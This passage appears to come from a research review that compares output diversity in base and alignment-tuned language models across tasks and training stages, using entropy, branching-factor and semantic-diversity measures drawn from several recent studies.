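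The formula for the optimum reconciles most of this. As β grows, the tuned model approaches the reference model, and as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the answers with the highest reward. A stronger KL penalty therefore preserves more of the reference model's variety, and removing the penalty would reduce it. This is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' objection, which is that the two weights are tied together. The proof about nonzero probabilities guarantees little in practice, since a minority answer with a probability of 0.0001 percent still counts as nonzero.

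### Where the theory stops

These results all apply to a model that has reached the optimum, and real training appears to stop well short of it. Pan and colleagues ran RLHF with a β of 0.01, which is so low that, at the optimum, almost any consistent preference should leave a single answer. Yet average diversity changed by at most 1.5 points from starting values between 37 and 41, and it rose slightly on one of the four models. Training lasted one pass through the data at a very low learning rate. The models had already been through alignment training, so they may have had less variety to lose, but they were far from giving one answer per prompt.

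GX-Chen and colleagues show that each step of training with the KL penalty follows a gradient towards the optimum, so the formula should still predict the direction of change. If an unfinished run resembles the optimum for a larger β, then practical training corresponds to a low power, the range in which the gap between the 60/40 and 90/10 tasks widened. That resemblance is an assumption, because a network shared across all tasks may not approach the optimum at the same pace on each of them.

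DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory but can produce different models in practice. The optimum is shared only if DPO's training data reflects the true share of raters who hold each preference, and many datasets contain a single judgment per pair. For such a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's relative advantage grows, without ever reaching a minimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity for this reason, often with near-zero probability even for the preferred answers.

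They also argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum favours the answer that people prefer, which it may not. For example, if the reference model makes the less popular answer 100 times as likely as the other, a 60 percent majority at a β of 0.1 multiplies the popular answer's odds by only 58, so the less popular answer stays ahead. But their claim goes further than the algebra supports, because DPO trained on the true preference shares would reach the same optimum in this case too. They are more convincing on the practical point that DPO's gradient weakens as training advances, so a model can stall while it still favours the wrong answer.

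The formula also applies to whole answers. Sharpening lowers total entropy unless all answers are equally likely. But a branching factor also depends on answer length, so a prediction about the total entropy gap between two tasks does not carry over directly to their branching factors.

SFT instead raises the probability of the example answers, and its optimum is a model that reproduces their distribution. Its objective has no reward to exponentiate and does not inherently favour a single answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can be less or more diverse than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can bring diversity towards the target from above or below. After ideal SFT, the model's answers to each task would be as varied as the examples for that task, so the choice of examples could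 equalize tasks, amplify their differences or change their order before preference tuning begins.

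## Base and tuned versions of the same model compared across tasks

The training objective allows either outcome, so deciding between them requires evidence from real models. Several groups have run the base and tuned versions of the same open-weight model on a common set of tasks. Where they publish enough numbers to calculate a spread ratio, tuning usually brings tasks closer together in absolute terms, but on both entropy scales the gaps between tasks shrink by less than overall variety does.

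### Branching factors on five tasks

The comparison by Yang and colleagues first appeared as Yang and Holtzman (2025), *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*. Its main experiments compare Llama-2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion) before and after alignment training. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unscaled before the 90 percent truncation.

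The exam questions come from MMLU. Cognac, the controlled-generation task, requires writing about a topic without using banned words. The news prompts come from BBC articles published between January and July 2024, after the Llama models' training data ended, and the story prompts come from 11 plots written by people. The fifth task uses 200 random strings.

The branching factor was two to five times lower in the tuned models overall, and up to ten times lower at the start of the answer, where the first version of the paper reported a drop from about 12 to 1.2. The branching factor usually declines during an answer in both versions of a model, but a tuned model that starts at 1.2 has little room to decline, so the ratio between the two should narrow as the answer goes on. Short answers give more weight to the early positions, so a task with short answers may show a larger drop for that reason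 alone.

The ratio of base to tuned branching factor was largest for random strings, at about 10. This is an entropy loss of 2.30 nats per token, compared with 0.69 to 1.61 for a twofold to fivefold reduction. Branching factor cannot fall below 1, so a tenfold drop requires a base value of at least 10. The task with the largest proportional drop therefore started with a high branching factor, as the equalizer account predicts.

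However, a random string has no correct response. A base model can only continue the noise, while a tuned model that receives the string as a chat message may well comment on it or ask what the user meant. The two versions would then be doing different tasks. Yang and colleagues also plot each task's values instead of tabulating them, so readers cannot calculate an exact spread ratio with or without the random strings.

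On every task, alignment training affected branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. The comparison averages the absolute difference in branching factor between each factor's settings, then expresses that average as a share of the total for all factors. The size of the effect also depends on the developer. The drop in branching factor was mildest for OLMo-2, an open model family added to the study later.

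### Spread ratios from four tasks

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) reports the values needed to calculate a spread ratio. The study's title at ICML is *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*. The ICML title mentions only preference alignment, but the study compares base models with fully tuned ones, which also went through supervised fine-tuning.

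The comparison covered three model families and four tasks: school mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. Each task had 100 prompts, with 100 answers sampled per prompt at a temperature of 1 and a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. Entropy was computed over the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which avoids the zeros that the 90 percent rule produces. The table gives the branching factors before and after tuning.

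| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.23 → 1.16 | 5.31 → 1.51 | 4.98 → 1.15 |
| Coding | 2.08 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.24 → 1.04 |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 | 7.80 → 2.53 | 9.49 → 1.71 |
| Story writing | 4.03 → 2.11 | 8.24 → 3.07 | 8.68 → 2.16 |

Cheng and colleagues average entropy per token before taking the exponential, so the logarithm of each entry is the task's mean entropy per token. They also report Canopy Entropy, the total entropy of an answer. It adds up the uncertainty at every step, including uncertainty about when to stop, without dividing by length. The next table gives the spread ratios calculated from their figures and the ratio of the tuned mean to the base mean for the two entropy measures.

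| Model family | Branching factor: spread ratio | Entropy per token: spread ratio | Entropy per token: ratio of means | Total entropy: spread ratio | Total entropy: ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 1.48 | 0.54 |

Measured by branching factor, the spread between tasks shrank after tuning in all three families, which supports the equalizer account. Measured by entropy per token, it shrank for Qwen and Gemma but grew by 61 percent for Llama. Llama's story and coding tasks show how the same data can support both accounts. Their branching factors, or effective options per token, were 8.24 and 4.96 in the base model and 3.07 and 1.27 in the tuned model, so the difference between them fell from 3.28 to 1.80. But the ratio between them rose from 1.7 to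 2.4, so the gap in entropy grew from 0.51 to 0.88 nats.

Llama also meets the stricter test for amplification on entropy per token. Its four tasks rank in the same order before and after tuning, the correlation between base and tuned values is 0.99, and the slope is 1.59. Leaving out each task in turn gives spread ratios between 1.47 and 1.70, so no single task accounts for the amplification.

In the other two families, the spread in entropy per token shrank proportionally less than the mean. Gemma's mean fell to 21 percent of its base value and its spread to 68 percent, so its tasks are further apart than before relative to the variety that remains. This holds when any one task is left out. Qwen's result is less stable. Its spread fell to 47 percent and its mean to 40 percent, but without the story task the spread fell further than the mean, to 25 percent against 33 percent. Qwen's base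 model also had a branching factor of only 1.23 on mathematics, so tuning had almost no variety to remove there.

The result changes again when measured by total entropy, with Llama looking equalizing and Gemma amplifying. Gemma's total entropy fell from 492 to 16 nats on coding but rose from 692 to 892 on stories. The total for stories rose even though each token became more predictable, because the stories got longer. Cheng and colleagues also report total entropy relative to average length, and the two figures together imply that Gemma's average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120.

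The Gemma case also shows how a slope can mislead. The spread in total entropy grew by 48 percent, even though the slope of 0.81 would suggest mild equalizing. The correlation is only 0.55, because tuning moved stories past sentence completion and coding below mathematics. The new spread therefore comes partly from new differences and only partly from amplification of old ones.

Four tasks are a very small sample, but the sampling errors that Cheng and colleagues report are too small to explain these disagreements. The absolute differences in branching factor support the equalizer account. One clear case on entropy per token supports the amplifier account, as does a broader pattern in relative terms, in which mathematics and coding lose nearly all their variety while stories and sentence completion keep more.

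### Whether the remaining entropy carries more meaning

Cheng and colleagues are mainly interested in how entropy affects the answers a reader sees. For each prompt and model, they measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the answers' meaning vectors, much as SBERT does. They then regressed this diversity on entropy per token. Because diversity lies between 0 and 1, the regression predicts its log-odds.

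The regression gives each task its own baseline, so the relationship cannot arise merely because stories have both high entropy and high diversity. It models the effect of length as a flexible curve that can differ between base and tuned models. It also controls for unusually open-ended prompts and general differences between model families.

With these controls, one standard deviation more entropy per token raises the log-odds of diversity by 0.688 in base models, which doubles the odds, and by 2.011 in tuned models, which multiplies the odds by about 7.5. At average entropy and a fixed length, tuned models were still less diverse than base models, by 0.325 in log-odds.

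The steeper slope may come from fitting straight lines to a curve. Tuned models mostly have low entropy and base models mostly have high entropy. If diversity rises quickly with entropy at first and then levels off, a straight line through the tuned models will be steeper than one through the base models, even if both follow the same curve. Cheng and colleagues allow for a curved effect of length, but their main regression is linear in entropy on the log-odds scale. They report that the result holds under other regression specifications, diversity measures and embedding models, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

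The results also depend on the diversity measure. Yang and colleagues found that branching factor correlated positively, negatively or not at all with a count of distinct word sequences, depending on the model and task.

The regression provides little direct evidence about differences between tasks. It uses the same slope for every task and assumes that tuning shifts diversity by the same amount on each, after controlling for entropy and length. It therefore cannot show whether the remaining entropy became more meaningful on some tasks than on others.

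The regression estimates its slopes from differences between prompts within a task, so applying them to differences between tasks is an extrapolation. If the slopes also held between tasks, a gap in entropy would have to shrink to about a third of its original size (0.688 / 2.011 = 0.34) before the matching gap in meaning began to shrink. The spread ratios for entropy per token are all above 0.34, so the gaps in meaning would have grown in all three families.

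They also found that in base models, longer answers to a prompt usually had lower entropy per token than shorter ones. Tuning raised the correlation between length and entropy in 11 of 12 comparisons, in one case from −0.41 to 0.61 (Qwen on coding). The exception was Llama on sentence completion. The shift suggests that tuned models write more when they have more options to choose from, but it concerns answers to the same prompt, so it supports neither account.

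### Random numbers, games and poems

Mathematics and coding problems have right answers, so losing variety on them may do no harm. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, chose tasks that call for unpredictability. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. One is Meta's Llama-Instruct, and the other three come from Tulu, an open training recipe: one with SFT only, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

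The simplest task was to generate a random integer from 0 to 10. Over 1,500 valid answers per model, the tuned models diverged from a uniform distribution about ten times as much as the base models or more, and Llama-Instruct answered "7" most of the time. The base models were still less uniform than a real random number generator. They also produced 7 more often than any other number, so tuning exaggerated an existing preference on this prompt.

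When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the three Tulu versions at 70 billion parameters used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, partly because they avoided repeats. Truly random sequences of this length most often contain three repeated numbers, and so did the base model's sequences. Every tuned model's sequences most often contained none.

In the games, the model played against a program that had access to the model's probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played the move that beats the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the most likely hiding place. The model therefore lost about as often as it made its most likely choice, so its loss rate measures how predictable it is. A perfectly random player would lose 33.3 percent of rounds in the first game and 14.3 percent in the second. The table gives the loss rates that West and Potts report,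 in percent.

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.9 | 33.1 | 49.4 | 24.5 |
| Tulu, SFT only | 51.4 | 59.1 | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| Tulu, DPO | 58.1 | 75.0 | 55.2 | 65.1 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 61.4 | 77.6 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| Llama-Instruct | 57.8 | 56.5 | 67.1 | 69.0 |

The base models were more predictable in rock-paper-scissors than in hide-and-seek, as expected, since the first game has three options and the second has seven. In Llama-Instruct this difference is almost gone at both sizes, which looks like equalizing. In the DPO and full Tulu versions, hide-and-seek is the more predictable game, and at 8 billion parameters the gap is slightly larger than the original one. The reversal fits neither account, because tuning replaced the old difference with a new one.

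Even here, whether tuning evens out or amplifies the difference between tasks depends on the scale. The smaller base model's loss rate exceeds a random player's by 14.6 points in rock-paper-scissors and 18.8 in hide-and-seek. For the smaller Llama-Instruct, the figures are 24.5 and 42.2, so on this scale the gap between the games grows from about 4 points to about 18. Two games are too few to say much about tasks in general, but they do show that tuning can remove a lot of variety from a task that needs it. The amplifier account therefore can't be defended by assuming that training spares such tasks.

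In a small creative test, West and Potts asked the 70B models for four-line poems on four everyday topics. Crowdworkers compared pairs of poems from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu version, judging 15 poems per topic separately on originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the preferred poem on one, and the most pleasant poem on none. Across poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If the judgments used in preference tuning are similar, tuning would do little to reward originality.

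### Longer answers that cover more views

A tuned model can score low on diversity without having lost information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that a tuned model often puts into one answer the information its base model spreads over several. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 questions about controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA dataset, many of them requests for advice.

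They drew five answers per question and measured similarity as the share of word stems that two answers have in common. Average similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. This is the usual loss of diversity, but the answers also became about 11 times as long on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the open-ended ones. Their helpfulness scores rose too, from 2.21 to 4.78 and from 3.08 to 4.94 respectively, on a five-point scale.

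Lake and colleagues then looked for content in the base answers that the tuned answer lacked. GPT-4 rated how fully the tuned answer covered each base answer and how helpful the base answer was. The tuned answer mostly covered the helpful base answers, and those with a lot of content it lacked tended to be unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides far more often. The chat model's position also varied less between samples.

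This is good evidence that measures of diversity between answers miss variety within an answer, but weaker evidence that nothing useful was lost. GPT-4 judged both coverage and helpfulness, and as a tuned model it may be biased toward answers that resemble its own. Lake and colleagues also left out LIMA's coding, rewriting and summarization questions, because these have narrow solutions or need different standards of quality.

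Their argument does not extend to the tasks that West and Potts chose. A survey of both sides is a sensible answer to a controversial question, but a player cannot hide in several places at once, and listing every integer from 0 to 10 does not pick one at random. The two papers are compatible if how much lower diversity matters depends on whether one answer can include several possibilities. Two tasks with the same diversity between answers may therefore differ greatly in how much variety a user gets.

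### What changes along with tuning

All these studies attribute the difference between two models to tuning, but other things also change, including the prompt and its chat template. Cheng and colleagues find that base models given story prompts often fall into "completion traps", where they add a short continuation to the instruction instead of writing the story. The entropy of that continuation doesn't reliably show how varied the base model's stories would be.

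Lake and colleagues also gave the base model a prompt with three worked examples, which makes it behave more like an assistant without any further training. The results give a rough idea of how much the prompt matters. Similarity between answers rose from 0.17 to 0.23 on the controversial questions, about a third of the full difference between base and chat models, and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the open-ended ones, more than half of the difference. The prompt's share varied considerably between these two fairly similar sets of questions, so the prompt could easily distort a comparison between tasks as different as coding and fiction.

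Answer length is another confounder, and whether tuning raises or lowers it is less predictable than these papers suggest. Cheng and colleagues write that tuned models generally produce longer answers, and their length distribution plots support this. But the average lengths implied by their entropy figures rose in only five of the 12 comparisons, fell in five and stayed about the same in two. A few base answers that run on for thousands of tokens would explain the discrepancy, since they raise the average without changing the typical length. Those answers also contribute heavily to total entropy. Yang and colleagues compare branching factors at matched lengths only between reasoning models and ordinary tuned models, so the comparison with base models remains uncorrected for length.

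Some of the base models' variety also consists of mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B on the science questions of MMLU, first with cautious sampling (a temperature of 0.6 with truncation) and then with the model's full, unmodified distribution. The base version's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 63.5 percent, while the tuned version's fell only from 78.5 to 75.9. West and Potts discarded answers in the wrong format and sampled until they had 20 poems of the right length, but this would not have removed nonsensical poems that fit the format.

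Finally, developers of closed models generally do not release a base version. Lake and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its answers to the controversial questions were more alike than those of any other model, with a similarity of 0.45. Without its base model, they could not measure how much of that similarity came from tuning. The evidence on tasks therefore comes from open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, and the spread ratios come from models of 8 to 12 billion.

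## Measurements after each training stage

A few developers publish the base model, the finished model, and the intermediate checkpoints saved after each training stage. Researchers can use these to see when variety disappears and whether tasks become more alike at the same time.

### Two lines from one base model

The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released both the checkpoints and the training data. Karouzos and colleagues followed its 7-billion-parameter base model through three separate lines of training:

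- The Think line teaches the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct line teaches the model to answer directly, with about 2.2 million SFT examples from a wider range of sources.
- The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

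After SFT, the Think and Instruct lines both go through DPO and then reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct outputs. The main measure is SBERT, the average distance in meaning between sixteen answers to the same prompt. For Think models, it excludes the reasoning and compares only the final answers.

In the Think line, SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity, averaged over the fifteen tasks. DPO removed another 4 percent of the base value, and reinforcement learning restored 4 percent. The Instruct line lost 38 percent by the end of SFT, another 23 percent in DPO and 5 percent in the last stage. The finished Think and Instruct models kept 38 and 34 percent of the base model's diversity, respectively, while the RL-Zero models kept 93 percent on average.

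Instruct SFT starts from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost most of the base model's diversity. Average SBERT fell from 0.323 in the base model to 0.120 after Think SFT, then rose to 0.190 after Instruct SFT. The 38 percent figure is therefore what remained of the earlier, larger loss after Instruct SFT restored some diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the data, since two related teachers cover a narrower range of answers than many sources do. This is plausible, but the lines also differ in starting point and answer format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues also describe the Think line's larger loss of diversity after SFT as uniform across tasks, but in their per-task scores the Think model was more diverse than the Instruct model at that stage on IFEval, which tests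 whether models follow precise instructions, and on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests.

They suggest that DPO had a small effect in the Think line because little was left for it to remove. If the preferred and rejected answers both resemble the model's usual answer, the training signal that separates them is weak. They did not measure this signal directly.

### The spread across fifteen tasks

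The per-task SBERT scores are enough to calculate the spread between tasks after every stage. The ratios and correlations in the table all compare a checkpoint with the base model.

| Checkpoint | Mean | Standard deviation across tasks | Spread ratio | Ratio of means | Correlation with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.323 | 0.107 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.120 | 0.051 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
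| Think, after DPO | 0.104 | 0.047 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Think, finished | 0.117 | 0.047 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.190 | 0.072 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.119 | 0.049 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Instruct, finished | 0.107 | 0.047 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Tasks moved closer together in absolute terms, as the equalizer account predicts, at the stages that removed the most variety. Nearly all of the narrowing happened during SFT in the Think line, and much of it happened during DPO in the Instruct line. Leaving out each task in turn gives spread ratios between 0.35 and 0.47 for the finished models, so no single task determines the ratio.

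At every checkpoint, however, the spread between tasks fell proportionally less than the mean, so the tasks differed more relative to the variety that remained. The standard deviation was 33 percent of the mean in the base model, 41 percent in the finished Think model and 44 percent in the finished Instruct model. The comparisons of base and tuned models by entropy per token gave a similar result for most model families, and these measurements extend it to more tasks and to a measure of meaning.

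The two lines end with similar averages, but tasks within each finished model still differ by a factor of almost four. SBERT ranges from 0.051 (GSM8K) to 0.199 (WritingPrompts) in the Think model, and from 0.057 (the algebra problems) to 0.207 (TL;DR, which asks for summaries of online posts) in the Instruct model. The similar averages therefore don't support a strong equalizer account, in which training brings every task to one low level.

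Part of the absolute narrowing is a floor effect. The average task lost about 0.21 on the SBERT scale, but the three mathematics tasks started between 0.146 and 0.198, so they could not have lost that much even if all their answers had become identical. Without them, the spread ratio rises from 0.44 to 0.56 in the Think line and to 0.60 in the Instruct line, so the remaining tasks still converged, but much less. Diversity on the mathematics tasks stayed above zero, and on two of the three, both models kept a larger share of it than they did on the average task.

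Training also changed the order of the tasks. XSum, a news summarization task, had the second-highest diversity in the base model, at 0.451, and fell to 0.092 in the Think model and 0.081 in the Instruct model. WildBench started lower, at 0.335, and finished above XSum in both models. The finished models' diversity across tasks correlates moderately with the base model's (0.54 and 0.57), so their differences between tasks come only partly from the base model.

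The remaining differences between tasks do not look like noise, because the two finished models' task scores correlate at 0.81, which is higher than either model's correlation with the base. The models' shared history may explain some of this similarity. After Instruct SFT, the task scores correlated at only 0.37 with those of the Think model it had started from, but by the end of the Instruct line the correlation was 0.90. The later stages seem to have reversed much of the change that Instruct SFT made to the pattern of scores. Both lines use the same pool of DPO prompts, which may have contributed, but the tasks themselves may also limit how much competent answers can vary.

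### Other measures of the same answers

The Vendi score is the effective number of different answers among the sixteen. Its average fell from 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in both finished models. The spread ratio is 0.30 for Think and 0.28 for Instruct, which looks like much stronger equalizing than under SBERT.

Since the Vendi score cannot fall below 1, the change in the spread between tasks should be compared with the change in the average amount above 1. That amount fell to 34 percent of its base value in the Think model and 31 percent in the Instruct model, and the spread shrank only slightly faster. The difference reverses on the logarithm of the score, which is an entropy. On that scale, the spread fell to 0.58 of its base value in Think and 0.54 in Instruct, while the mean fell further, to 0.49 and 0.46. Tasks moved closer together in absolute terms on both scales, but relative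 to the mean they converged slightly on the original scale and moved apart on the logarithmic one.

Variety of wording changed differently. Average EAD, which measures distinct word sequences, rose after training. The spread ratio is 1.22 for Think and 0.98 for Instruct, and the correlations with the base model are negative, at −0.46 and −0.57. Stories and questions about contested values scored lowest in the base model but were among the highest in the tuned models. Training reversed many of the old differences, so the increased spread in the Think line is not amplification.

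The sampling settings also affect the spread across tasks. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. At the recommended settings, the base model's SBERT scores have a standard deviation across tasks of 0.126, compared with 0.107 in the main experiment. They did not repeat this check on the tuned models, so the spread ratio at a higher temperature is unknown.

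### Errors and the effect of reasoning

Some of the narrowing occurs because training removes mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base model's answers had a diversity of 0.411, the third-highest of the fifteen tasks, but its correct programs alone had a diversity of only 0.123. The Instruct model scored 0.093 on all its answers and 0.091 on the correct ones. Nearly all of the apparent loss of diversity on this task therefore came from the removal of wrong programs.

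Karouzos and colleagues made the same separation for six tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10 percent of the loss on HumanEval, 38 percent on MBPP (another programming benchmark), 57 to 64 percent on the mathematics tasks, and 83 percent on IFEval.

The equalizing remains when only correct answers are compared. Across the six tasks, the Instruct line's spread ratio is 0.32 for all answers and 0.44 for correct ones, and its ratios of means are 0.35 and 0.50. The spread therefore fell by a slightly larger proportion than the mean in both cases. Among correct answers, this difference is due to IFEval. Without it, the spread and the mean both fell to 51 percent. The figures for correct answers also have a selection problem, because a prompt counts only if a model answered it correctly at least twice, so the base model's scores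 come from fewer and probably easier prompts than the tuned model's.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' low diversity came from writing out their reasoning. They suppressed the reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section, so the models went straight to their answers. They conclude that diversity did not recover on any task and that the loss is therefore in the models' weights.

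Their per-task scores support this for most tasks, but not for summarization. Suppressing the finished Think model's reasoning raised its SBERT score on TL;DR from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Scores also rose on two news datasets, from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.092 to 0.167 on XSum. Because the increases were concentrated in a few tasks, the spread ratio rose from 0.44 to 0.77. The same weights can therefore look strongly or weakly equalizing, depending on whether the model reasons before answering.

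Much of the recovered variety may be poor output. The share of TL;DR summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference fell from 38 to 12.5 percent, and the share for CNN/DailyMail fell from 98 to 50 percent. The developers also hadn't trained the model to answer this way. Still, the result weakens the claim that the loss is independent of format, and it affects the spread between tasks more than the average.

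### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models show the effect of training a base model with rewards alone. Four of them started from the same Olmo 3 base. One was rewarded for mathematics, one for code, one for instruction following, and one for a general mixture.

The tasks did not move closer together in any of the four models. Mean SBERT was between 87 and 99 percent of its base value, while the spread ratios ranged from 1.06 to 1.15. For the mathematics, code and general models, the slope of tuned on base scores was between 1.05 and 1.07, just above the threshold that indicates amplification. The instruction-following model had a slope of 0.83. Its larger spread came mostly from new differences between tasks, as its diversity on CRUXEval, which tests predicting what a program does, rose from 0.239 to 0.491.

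The amplification is too small to rely on. Leaving out HumanEval, where most of these models solved only a few percent of the problems, lowers the three slopes to between 1.01 and 1.03. It is safer to conclude that this kind of training left the base model's differences between tasks almost unchanged.

The RL-Zero models preserved variety but were less accurate than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, they answered 50 to 61 percent of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of skipping SFT and DPO from the effect of changing the model less.

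Karouzos and colleagues also compared reward types and found that, on average, instruction-following rewards preserved 99 percent of the base model's diversity and code rewards 88 percent. They suggest that a strict pass-or-fail test on programs leaves fewer acceptable answers. This fits the training objective, since the set of rewarded answers limits how much variety can remain.

### Branching factors after each stage

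Yang and colleagues measured branching factors at intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-2, the previous generation of the same family. At 7 billion parameters, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. At 13 billion, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent.

In checkpoints from RLHFlow, an open project on preference tuning, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT and to 2.17 after preference tuning. Measured in nats per token, about 87 percent of the reduction happened during SFT.

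Together with the Olmo 3 results, these figures make it unlikely that one stage is always responsible for the loss. Even two sizes of the same model differ. However, all the measurements come from one story-writing task, so they provide no comparison between tasks and cannot distinguish the equalizer account from the amplifier account.

### Differences between questions in one benchmark

*The Alignment Tax* tests a different chain of models on 200 TruthfulQA questions, from the base version of Mistral-7B to an SFT version to Zephyr, which adds DPO. Ten answers per question formed an average of 9.28 groups for the base model, 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO.

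The paper attributes the loss of diversity to DPO because the share of questions with only one group rose from 0 to 1.5 percent (three questions) after SFT, then to 4 percent (eight questions) after DPO. But the average number of groups fell by almost exactly the same amount in each stage.

A second training chain further weakens the case against DPO. In Tulu 3, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT and rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning. Only one of 200 questions ended with a single group. The paper concludes that the outcome depends on the training recipe, which fits the evidence better than blaming one method.

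Token entropy fell more during DPO than during SFT. The paper reports a mean of 1.175 nats in the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. SFT removed 10 percent of the entropy, and DPO removed 26 percent of what was left. These means show the overall decline, but not whether entropy became more similar across questions.

The published figures for Qwen3-14B are enough to test the spread across questions. The average number of groups fell from 9.26 in the base model to 3.58 in the tuned one. The base model's entropy over the groups averaged 2.158 nats, out of a possible 2.303. Given that mean and the two questions with a single group, the standard deviation of the entropy across questions was at most 0.52 nats. Taking the average number of groups into account lowers this limit to about 0.46 nats.

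In the tuned model, 57 of the 200 questions had an entropy of exactly 0, so the other 143 must have averaged 1.16 nats to produce the reported mean of 0.832. The standard deviation across all 200 questions was therefore at least 0.53, the value it would have if those 143 questions all had the same entropy. This means the spread between questions grew by about 15 percent or more. The reported averages don't show whether the spread in the number of groups grew or shrank.

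This is amplification on the paper's scale, but the ceiling makes it weak evidence about the underlying distributions. The number of groups also depends on the limit on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, the tuned model averaged 3.02 groups with a limit of 40 tokens, 7.46 with a limit of 100 and 8.30 with a limit of 200. Longer answers share a smaller proportion of their word fragments by chance, so the grouping method separates them more readily. With the 200-token limit, the tuned model is near the ceiling too.

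The questions also come from one benchmark, so training could increase the spread among them while reducing the spread between factual questions, programs and stories.

### Similar answers already after SFT

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* examines whether alignment training creates similarity among answers to open-ended requests, such as naming songs for a rainy night, or reveals a tendency that was already there. It draws 50 answers to each of 100 requests from two sizes of Tulu 3 and two of Olmo 3. The table gives the average similarity in meaning between answers, where 1 would mean the vectors representing them all point the same way.

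| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3.1, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The paper emphasizes that answers were already very similar after SFT and that later stages increased the similarity only modestly. That description fits Olmo 3 better than Tulu 3. DPO reduced the remaining distance between answers (1 minus the similarity score) by about a third in both Tulu models and by 13 to 15 percent in the Olmo models.

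Requests that produced the most similar answers after one stage usually did so after the next, with rank correlations between consecutive stages ranging from 0.870 to 0.994. For this set of requests, DPO and reinforcement learning mostly preserved the differences present after SFT. The Think line showed a similar pattern, as its task scores after SFT and at the end of training had a correlation of 0.94. But in the Instruct line, the correlation between the SFT and DPO scores was only 0.44.

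A preserved order is compatible with both accounts. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* starts this comparison after SFT, leaving out base models because the special prompts they need would confound the result. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the similarity SFT caused.

To look for an earlier origin, the paper prompts three base models for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With a plain opening, such as "Here is a metaphor about time", the answers were fairly varied. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might begin, made them much more alike. Llama 3.1 then compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers, but its most common image for language, a bridge, appeared in only 21 percent. The topics therefore already differed in how often a base model gave its most common answer.

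In a further experiment, the Llama base model again developed favourite images for most of the five topics after fine-tuning on about a thousand general examples, even though only thirty of these were metaphors and none of those were about the topics. When the training data also included one metaphor using the model's existing favourite image, that image became more common, reaching 48 to 92 percent of answers depending on the topic. A single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect.

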